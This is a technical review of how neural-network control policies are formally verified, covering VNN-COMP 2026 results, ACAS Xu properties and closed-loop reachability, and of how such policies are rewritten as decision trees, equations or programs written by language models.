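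Verifying a ReLU network is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that shows where the difficulty comes from by turning logic puzzles, a classic hard problem, into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true or false, and the output can reach 1 only if some combination of true and false statements solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

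However, typical cases are easier than the worst case. Four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 statements each.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

ACAS Xu became the standard test for verifiers because its networks are small and its requirements are easy to state. Simulation could not rule out that one of the 45 networks that replaced its table gives dangerous advice in some small region of encounters. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. For this property, X is a box of encounters with a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings and high speeds. Y contains every output that advises "clear of conflict".

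Their verifier, Reluplex, builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the network as a list of linear equations plus one ReLU rule per unit. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs violations as it goes. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, and can often avoid doing so. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

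In 2017 a single query could take from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition used 186 queries based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware helped, but much of the gain came from better algorithms.

These proofs are narrow. In the head-on property, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in under a second. The proof rules out absurd advice at the last moment, but it does not show that the system warns the pilot early enough. None of the ten properties requires the networks to match the original table, and Boniol and colleagues found that the networks often do not match it. An engineer who wanted either assurance would have to write and prove another property.

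### Straight lines instead of separate cases

The leading verifiers avoid most of the splitting by enclosing each undecided unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input h can lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the unit's bent graph, and the lower line passes under the bend. This is called *linear relaxation*. The verifier carries the lines through the network as formulas in x instead of plain numbers, so it does not lose track of the fact that different units depend on the same input.

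In the two-unit example, ReLU(x + 1) is always on and equals x + 1. ReLU(x) is undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1, so it lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1) − αx

The left side is never below 0. The right side can reach 2 if α is 0, but it is exactly 1 if α is 1. Setting α to 1 therefore gives the verifier the true range of 0 to 1 without splitting anything.

The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α across the whole network by adjusting them gradually, as training does with weights. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses *branch and bound*: it splits a unit or the input range, computes new bounds for each part, discards the parts it has proved safe and splits the rest again. The β in the name refers to extra numbers used to include the result of each split in the bounds. Graphics processors speed this up by handling many parts in parallel.

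α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Eleven teams took part, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a year earlier. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. A deliberately simple entry, which combined linear relaxation with a quick search for counterexamples but never split anything, solved 1,551. The harder half of the queries therefore seems to need splitting or something equally elaborate.

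| Networks | Parameters in each | What the queries ask | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice obey the ten properties? | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace's predictors of component wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | Does the predicted remaining life respond sensibly to changes in the sensor data? | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to pixels? | 18 of 18 |
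| Two classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| Three road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but some of its queries change only a single pixel, so most units stay on or stay off throughout. The transformer queries are also harder than average because the team that proposed them removed those that a basic method could prove. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200. But the team had also removed nearly all queries with counterexamples, so this benchmark can hardly expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

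The road-sign result is discouraging in another way, because all 36 answers were counterexamples. The classifiers correctly recognise up to 96 per cent of German signs, but no verifier could prove that the label for any of the selected signs would stay the same under the specified pixel changes.

Verifiers contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer in a vehicle rounds numbers, so an output very close to the border of Y may fall on the wrong side in practice. An assessor who accepts a proof is therefore also relying on the software that produced it. The organisers hope eventually to require each "safe" verdict to come with a written proof that a separate program could check.

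### Proofs about what happens over time

A policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still reach an unsafe state. To prove that the closed loop avoids unsafe states, the verifier starts from a set of possible states, bounds the actions the policy could take in them, and uses a model of the vehicle to bound the states that could follow. It repeats this for each time step and checks that none of the resulting sets includes an unsafe state.

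Small errors in the bounds can grow quickly. Suppose a drone is x metres off its line, and each second its policy moves it by a = −x/2, which halves the distance. If it starts within 1 metre of the line, it will be within a millimetre after ten seconds. But a crude verifier might bound the position and the action separately. It would add a position between −1 and 1 to a movement between −0.5 and 0.5, and get a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bounds would be 58 metres on either side. Better verifiers keep track of the link between position and action, but their bounds still get somewhat looser with every step.

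Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four verifiers on 12 closed-loop problems. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down, and the policy must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four proved this in about three seconds of computing or less. Verifying the height controller of a small drone, another of the problems, took one verifier 33 seconds and another almost an hour. A third succeeded only for a range of starting positions and speeds a hundred times narrower in each direction.

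No verifier solved the full version of a spacecraft-docking problem, in which the craft must stay below a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target. Simulations suggest that the policy is safe, but one verifier's team reports that the computed reachable set "explodes over time". The problem also leaves hardly any room for overestimation in that set, because at the fastest and closest starting point the craft already moves at 0.396 metres per second against a limit of 0.403.

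A closed-loop proof also depends on the model of the world, including how a pilot is assumed to respond to advice. In one vertical collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above another and descending towards it. A network advises the pilot once a second, for example "do not descend", and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot may respond to most advice with one of three accelerations. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, sinking at 22.5 feet per second, and the network immediately and repeatedly advises against descending. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, 9.4 feet per second squared, the separation is 111, 103 and 104 feet after one, two and three seconds. If the pilot always chooses the gentlest, 8.05 feet per second squared, the separation is 111, 100.1 and 98 feet, which breaks the 100-foot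 limit.

The verifiers that attempted the problem simplified it by fixing the pilot's strategy, because a pilot who chooses among three accelerations each second for ten seconds can produce 59,049 sequences. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved the system safe for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and found a violation for one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. Neither result covers a pilot who changes the choice of acceleration during the ten seconds.

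The result of verification can depend even on the timing of the computer's commands. Three verifiers proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time, assuming that it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, which can only model continuous updates, found that the same controller fails. A proof about a car would also depend on assumptions about tyre grip, brake delay and the behaviour of other drivers, and engineers would have to support those assumptions with tests.

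Closed-loop verifiers also handle much smaller networks than one-step verifiers do. None of the controllers in the comparison had more than a thousand units or 12 inputs. The comparison used the same problems as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verifiers solved essentially the same ones as before, although one verifier had become several times faster.

### Mapping the unsafe region

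A counterexample shows that a fault exists but not how widespread it is. *Enumeration* computes all the inputs in X that lead to unsafe outputs, a set also called the *preimage* of Y.

The toy braking policy from the first section is small enough to analyse by hand. Suppose it must never accelerate when the car would reach the one ahead in less than six seconds at the present closing speed. If the gap is g metres and the closing speed is c metres per second, the rule applies when g is less than 6c. The policy's three formulas show that it accelerates whenever g is greater than about 5c + 8.8. It therefore breaks the rule when g lies between 5c + 8.8 and 6c, which is possible only at closing speeds above 8.8 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, for example, it accelerates very slightly if the gap is between 58.8 and 60 metres. On a plot of gaps up to 100 metres against closing speeds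 up to 15 metres per second, the unsafe region is a thin wedge covering 1.3 per cent of the area. Its shape shows an engineer that the policy mishandles fast approaches from a distance, which a single counterexample would not reveal.

Enumeration is harder than finding one counterexample. It is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. For larger networks, the exact answer may also consist of so many small fragments that it fills the computer's memory and is impossible to read.

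Approximate methods are much faster. Marzari and colleagues compare them on networks for vertical collision avoidance and other control tasks:

| Task and method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance, exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance, PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance, RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
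| Aircraft rejoining a formation, PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation, RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP computes bounds that are certain to hold, while RF-ProVe relies partly on random samples, so its result is only probably correct. On the collision-avoidance task, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. The 9.5 per cent missing from its map of unsafe inputs matters more than the 0.06 per cent error, because an input outside the map may still be unsafe. The map is good enough for deciding where to collect more training data or hand control to a backup, but not for certifying that everything outside it is safe.

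### Cameras, memory and other agents

These methods cannot handle most of the policies that steer cars and robots today. The largest vision transformer in the 2026 transformer benchmark has 76,000 parameters, while Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion, more than 400,000 times as many. The *attention* layers in both models are another obstacle. These layers calculate how strongly each part of the input should influence every other part. They multiply varying quantities together and use exponentials, so their behaviour does not divide into a limited number of linear cases, and straight lines fit it less closely.

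Memory causes a different problem, because a policy that remembers earlier observations stores them as numbers in an internal state. Its next action depends on that state as well as on the current observation. Verification therefore requires determining which internal states can arise, since including impossible ones may produce a counterexample that could never happen. Marzari and colleagues consider it intractable to compute exactly which internal states are unsafe, even if the possible ones were known.

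When several agents share a space, the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Verifying each agent separately avoids this growth, but it does not always show that the agents are safe together. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor may step to the same side and collide, even if each has a policy that provably avoids a stationary obstacle. Researchers have yet to establish when separate proofs are enough.

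For policies that rely on cameras, the most fundamental difficulty is stating the property to be proved. To prove that a car always brakes for a pedestrian, an engineer would have to define the set of all images in which a pedestrian is in the way, which nobody can do. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and could replace the network.

Engineers therefore usually prove *local robustness* instead. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the image. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the changes come from moving an indoor robot's camera, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best verifiers solved 99 of its 100 queries, but such a proof does not cover the view from one step to the left, or a different person in different light.

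### Ways around the limits

One way to handle images is to put a model of the camera in front of the policy. Researchers did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. They joined the two networks so that the verifier had four inputs instead of every pixel in an image. In the competition, nine verifiers solved all 60 queries about whether the combined network stays close to a simple linear formula. The result holds for every image the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce a wet taxiway or a parked fuel truck, the proof does not cover them, so the developer must also show that the generated images represent what the real camera will see.

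Some useful properties need no definition because they compare two outputs of the same network. For instance, a braking policy should never brake less when the closing speed rises and nothing else changes. An engineer can prove this for the toy policy from its three formulas, which multiply the closing speed by 0.75, 0.1 and 0.85. All three numbers are positive, and the output does not jump where the formulas meet, so a higher closing speed always means more braking. Collins Aerospace's queries include similar requirements. The standard language for such queries originally could not describe properties that involve running the same network twice, but a version released in 2026 can. Checking such properties catches some absurd behaviour, but a policy that always brakes far too late could still satisfy them.

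A developer can also choose a policy that is easier to verify, for example by rewriting the network as a decision tree or a short program. Another option is to prove the safety of a simpler component that overrides the network when necessary. If the developer must keep the network, they can train it to be easier to verify. Whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights using individual inputs, *set-based training* passes a small region around each input through the network and adjusts the weights so that the outputs for the whole region are good. This tends to keep the reachable sets small.

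Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks of the same size that steer a simulated robot around an obstacle to a goal, one with ordinary training and one with set-based training. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds to prove the ordinary network safe and 2.3 seconds for the other. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop verifier based on α,β-CROWN, took 135 and 22 seconds. A third verifier, JuliaReach, could prove only the network with set-based training safe. Since both networks are safe, the only gain is that safety is easier to prove.

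With images, this approach reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that their developers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the standard-sized network labelled 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8 steps, which a person would barely notice, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. A classifier that mislabels about four photographs in ten is of no use in a car, whatever can be proved about the rest. For now, training for verifiability is realistic for small controllers that receive a few numbers, but not for networks that interpret camera images.

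## Can a policy be rewritten as a tree, a program or an equation?

When a network is too hard to explain or verify, a developer can try to replace it with a policy whose every step a person can read and software can check. The usual choice is a *decision tree*, a set of nested yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A very small one for a car might be:

- If the gap is 30 metres or more, hold speed.
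- If the gap is under 30 metres and closing at more than 5 metres per second, brake hard.
- If the gap is under 30 metres and closing at 5 metres per second or less, brake gently.

The questions and outcomes are the tree's *nodes*, and the outcomes are also called *leaves*. This tree has two questions and three leaves, so it has five nodes. To prove that the car always brakes hard when the gap is under 20 metres and closing at more than 8 metres per second, an engineer checks which leaves those situations can reach. They can reach only the second leaf, which completes the proof. For a single decision, a tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 checks, whereas a network with 30 undecided units can need more than a billion.

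### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Many researchers keep the network and train a simpler model, a *surrogate*, to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use a readable model from the start when the stakes are high. If a surrogate copied the network perfectly, the network would be unnecessary. Its explanations are wrong wherever it differs from the network, so a surrogate that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time gives a wrong explanation in one case out of ten. Users cannot tell which cases those are.

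Even a surrogate that matches the network's outputs may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS's scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a program that used only those two factors could produce similar scores. A surrogate for a driving policy could mislead in the same way. Vehicles ahead nearly always show brake lights when they slow down, so a surrogate based on brake lights would closely match a network that responds to the shrinking gap, except when the vehicle ahead has broken brake lights.

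Rudin says the standard objection to readable models, that they perform worse, is a myth when the data consist of naturally meaningful quantities. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data.

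This evidence comes from single predictions about people and equipment, whereas a driving policy acts many times a second and each error changes its next inputs. Rudin also accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether control policies lose performance when developers make them readable.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

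Learning a good decision tree by trial and error is difficult. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree scored 104 out of 200. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then uses it as a *teacher* for the tree:

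1. Run the network and record each state it visits, with the action it takes there.
2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the network predicts after action a, and V(s) is the total it predicts for its own choice. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst mistake possible in that state.
3. Draw a training sample from the record in proportion to the weights, and fit a tree to it.
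4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and look up what the network would have done in each. Add these to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 deals with the closed loop, where the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visits, so the tree needs examples of how to recover from those states.

The weights matter because a wrong action does little harm in most states. Suppose the worst action on an empty road loses 0.1 points of reward, while the worst action behind a braking lorry loses 10. VIPER then draws the second state 100 times as often. If the record contains 1,000 states of the empty road and 10 with the lorry, the lorry makes up 1 per cent of the record but half of the training sample. Without the weights, a tree could get every lorry state wrong and still match the network in 99 per cent of the record. The weights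 depend on the reward, though, so if the developers set too small a penalty for collisions, VIPER will give the lorry states too little weight.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the team proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Toy version of the video game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
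| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input changes do not alter its action in five sampled states |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. Without the weights, the Atari tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

The toy game shows the benefit of a checkable policy most clearly. A standard logic solver found that the 31-node tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and missed it. Bastani and colleagues used this counterexample to find the part of the tree that chose a bad action, and added one question at the top to override it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so the conversion had introduced the fault, but nobody could tell whether the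 network had other faults.

The proofs have limits that also affect network verification. The team could not prove that the Atari tree never loses, because they had no mathematical model of the game's dynamics. The cart-pole proof used a linear approximation of the true physics. In 2018 trees were much faster to verify than networks. Checking one state of the Atari tree took under three seconds, whereas Reluplex took between 12 seconds and more than an hour on a network for the same game. Verifiers for small networks have since become much faster, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

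Later work found weaknesses in the trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best balance between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the tree performs poorly whenever a tree cannot represent the teacher's behaviour well. Smooth control is such a case. The drone policy in the previous section is one short formula, a = −x/2, but a tree whose leaves hold fixed actions has to approximate it in steps. The tree needs 50 leaves to stay within 0.01 of the formula for every x between −1 and 1.

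### Trees that learn without a teacher

*Differentiable decision trees* avoid the copying step. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy's numbers in small steps, which works only if a small adjustment changes the output slightly. A yes-or-no question instead jumps from one answer to the other. A differentiable tree therefore replaces each answer with a number between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

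Here x is the inputs, w is their weights, b is the threshold, and α sets how sharply y changes around that threshold. The tree follows both branches and mixes their actions in the proportions y and 1 − y.

For example, the question could be "is the gap under 30 metres?" with α = 0.2. "Yes" means braking at 6 metres per second squared, and "no" means not braking. At 25 metres, the weight y on "yes" is 0.73, so the car brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared. At 35 metres, y is 0.27 and the car brakes at 1.6. This mixture can be trained, but it is hardly easier to read than a network because every leaf affects every action.

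Earlier researchers made the tree readable after training by turning each soft question into a hard one. The car then brakes at 6 when the gap is 25 metres and doesn't brake at all when it is 35, so its policy is no longer the one that was trained. The conversion also keeps only the most heavily weighted input in each question. If the weights were 1.0 for the gap and 0.9 for the closing speed, the readable version would ignore the closing speed.

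Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, keep the tree's questions strictly yes-or-no throughout training and use the soft version only to calculate the adjustments, so engineers read the same tree that was trained. Each leaf holds a short linear formula instead of a fixed action, which lets the tree steer smoothly without a separate leaf for each steering angle. In six simulated tasks, four of them driving, these trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, by up to 33 per cent in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. The team also tested them on simulated stretches of two American motorways. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a demonstration in which such a tree controlled one of 14 small robots driving in a figure of eight.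 In every case the tree received numbers such as positions and speeds, not camera images.

Some problems need only a very small tree. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained a soft tree to plan bridge maintenance and came within about 2.4 per cent of a neural network's result. After conversion and pruning, the tree had a single question with two outcomes and performed comparably. The question compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, so it is harder to read than a simple test. But an agency that must repair a bridge once more than 10 per cent of it is in the worst condition can add that rule directly to the tree.

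### Equations and behaviour trees

An equation can be the most compact policy of all. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. If p is the car's position and v its velocity, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

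- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.03, when the car is moving right, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.03, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. A reader can try a few values and see that the policy mostly pushes the way the car is already moving. An engineer can also calculate exactly where it switches from one action to another.

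*Symbolic regression* searches for both the form of an equation and its numerical constants, usually by combining and mutating candidate formulas and keeping the best. In 2018 Daniel Hein, Steffen Udluft and Thomas Runkler compared two versions of this search on three control benchmarks. Formulas selected for reward did better than formulas selected for resembling an existing policy. A short formula has limited capacity, and imitation uses some of it to reproduce unimportant details of the existing policy.

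Equations become harder to follow as terms accumulate. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the next job in a workshop:

if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. A planner can see that high variation counts strongly against the choice, but she has to know all five quantities and do the calculation to predict a particular decision.

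*Behaviour trees*, which game developers devised for computer-controlled characters and roboticists later adopted, organise whole tasks instead of single commands. A warehouse robot might run through the following list several times a second and act on the first line that applies:

1. If a person is within 2 metres, stop.
2. If the battery is below 20 per cent, drive to the charger.
3. Otherwise, fetch the next box.

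The order guarantees that neither of the lower lines can move the robot while its sensors report a person within 2 metres, even if a neural network controls the fetching. The guarantee depends on the sensors and on how quickly the robot can stop. People usually write behaviour trees by hand, but Michele Colledanchise, Ramviyas Parasuraman and Petter Ögren have evolved them automatically and tested them on a version of the video game Super Mario.

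### Programs written by language models

A program can combine questions, formulas and loops, but the number of possible programs is enormous. Early methods limited the search to a small language made for the task, and some used a trained network to guide the search. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that such languages need careful design and restrict what the policy can do. Language models now write policies in ordinary programming languages instead. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes one such system, in which the model also uses images of the policy's behaviour to diagnose failures. On two standard control tasks, its programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO.

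Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write a Python program for each of six Atari games. The program plays a game, the model receives a record of what happened and revises the program, and after 20 games the team keeps the best version. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's present height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to

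predicted height = present height + 5 × change in height per step

and halved the distance at which the paddle stops adjusting. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21. A reader can check this line and also see its weakness. A ball 10 pixels from the wall and approaching it at 4 pixels a step will bounce before five steps have passed, so another line has to deal with bounces.

The programs beat PPO on three of the six games even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps, and lost to it on the other three. These results are based on the best game in each run, which favours lucky programs, and safety depends more on the worst game. Revision was also erratic, and in 28 per cent of games the score fell by more than a quarter from the game before.

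Separating a program's structure from its numbers had a practical advantage in a test on the game Flappy Bird. Researchers changed the game's physics in eight ways, for example by making gravity stronger. In many cases the programs still worked unchanged, and in others refitting the numbers was enough. Refitting did not help when gravity was reversed, because the program needed different logic.

For simulated robots, a language model writes a list of meaningful quantities, such as body posture and forward speed, and a numerical search finds how strongly each should affect each motor. The search handles the numbers because, according to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization*, language models are inefficient at guessing good numerical values. The resulting policy is close to an equation with named terms.

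A readable program can still depend on a neural network that engineers cannot interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes several systems in which a language model assembles a robot program from existing skills. A line such as "grasp the cup" is clear, but if a neural network carries out the grasp, reading the whole program does not tell an engineer when the grasp will fail.

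### A map of the next few actions

The methods so far describe a policy in every situation, but *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes only what it is likely to do next. The method simulates the policy many times from the present state and groups the runs into a tree by the action taken at each step. The tree might show a health official that the policy will send vaccines to one city first, and that there is a 70 per cent probability it will send them to a second city next. The official can inspect this plan before approving the first action. The team tested the method on a grid puzzle, vaccine distribution and cyber security.

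The user limits the size of the tree and how far it may depart from the policy. To keep the tree small, the software merges rare actions into more common branches, choosing the branch whose action the policy rates best for those runs. Mern and colleagues' method can also make the tree binding, so that the policy may choose only among the actions shown at each step. This guarantees that the policy follows the tree, but it may exclude the right response to an unexpected event. If a dangerous event occurs in one simulated run in 10,000, a tree built from 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

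### Deploying the tree or only explaining with it

A proof about the tree applies to the policy in use if the developer deploys the tree itself. If she deploys the network and uses the tree to explain it, the network remains unverified wherever the two disagree. Suppose they agree on 99 per cent of 1,000 recorded decisions, and the 10 disagreements are the only decisions in which a pedestrian was in the road. The tree might brake in all 10 and the network in none. An engineer could then prove that the tree always brakes for pedestrians, but the car would still hit them because it runs the network.

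A developer can reduce this risk by measuring agreement separately in dangerous states. If the tree and the network agree in 300 independent dangerous states, the zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent confidence that they differ in fewer than 1 per cent of such states. Proving that they agree everywhere would require verifying the network, which the tree was meant to avoid.

Overall agreement is also a poor guide to how well a surrogate would perform as a replacement. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted several simple models to a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78 per cent of states but achieved only 45.6 per cent of the network's score. A *logistic regression*, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, agreed in 73 per cent of states and achieved 198.4 per cent of the network's score.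 The regression would be the better policy to deploy, but as an explanation of the network it gives the wrong action in more than a quarter of states.

A deployed tree needs its own tests, because it is a new policy with its own faults, like the toy Pong tree that missed balls near the edge. But it restores part of what DO-178C requires. Each leaf becomes a line of code, so coverage analysis shows which leaves the tests never reach. If a ground-warning tree had learned to give no warning when the landing gear was down, that rule would appear as a branch that an engineer could find and delete. The thresholds would still not be traceable to requirements, because they come from the training data.

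### How much performance is lost

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Five of their results show the range:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Tree as a share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot | 355 | 355 | 100% |
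| Lunar lander, with on-off engines | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d, a simulated walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the lunar lander network had learned quirks of its training that the simpler tree left out. They attribute the losses on the last two tasks to the limit on the number of leaves. VIPER's much larger HalfCheetah tree kept 96 per cent of its teacher's score, but that teacher was less than half as good.

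These results only partly support Rudin. The trees lost about half the score on the running and walking robots, even though the inputs there, joint angles and speeds, are meaningful quantities. Meaningful inputs are not enough if the task needs finely graded movements that a tree reproduces badly. Kohler and colleagues compared roughly 40,000 simplified policies and found that no form was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity on Pong, and a small neural network did so on the lunar lander. On Seaquest, an Atari game described by 180 numbers, none of the simplified policies reached the target score.

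Scores can also give a misleading picture of what a policy has learned. The Walker2d program in *Code to Control* moved only about 3 metres in 1,000 steps but still scored 1,389, because the reward includes points for staying upright. The tree for the same robot scored higher, but its results varied more than twice as much as the network's.

### Can people follow the result?

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished between tracing one decision and understanding the whole policy. A large tree can make the first easy and the second impractical. The 9,757-node HalfCheetah tree has 4,879 leaves. If it is evenly balanced, a reader can trace any one decision in about 13 questions. Reviewing every leaf at one a minute would take her 81 hours, and she would probably have forgotten the first leaves by the end. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*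 (2024) makes the same criticism of VIPER's larger trees, arguing that software can always list the rules behind an action but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

Pruning makes trees smaller but can remove the branches that handle emergencies. The most successful method that Ringer and Tokic tested removes the nodes that the policy visits least often, runs the policy again and restores them if the score drops too far. One lunar lander tree shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its average score fell from 237 to 206. An emergency that arises once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly not occur in a test of 100 runs, so the method can delete the response to it without lowering the score. A developer who prunes a safety-critical tree should protect the emergency branches by hand or include emergencies in the test.

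The number of leaves is only a proxy for readability, and few researchers have tested readability with people. In a study with 34 people, Paleja and colleagues found that participants rated the trees easier to simulate and quicker to check than neural networks. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared trees, text and program code as ways to explain simple taxi and motorway policies. Trees and text were both useful, and the best form depended on the person. Older studies of classification models also found trees easier to understand than equations. These results favour small trees, but they do not show that anyone can predict how a car with a 1,000-leaf policy will behave over the next ten seconds.

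### The inputs must already mean something

One path in Qian and colleagues' spacecraft tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending faster than 0.05, its angular velocity is at most 0.02, and it is descending faster than 0.1. A path of the same length in their tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man takes action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. The spacecraft's inputs are physical measurements, whereas F13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the screen. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the second path into words, it could only repeat that F13 was above its threshold.

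They also tested whether 50 people could work out the Ms. Pac-Man tree's actions from such numbers. Even a perfect result would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds, because they could do this without knowing whether F13 stands for a ghost, a wall or anything else they could name.

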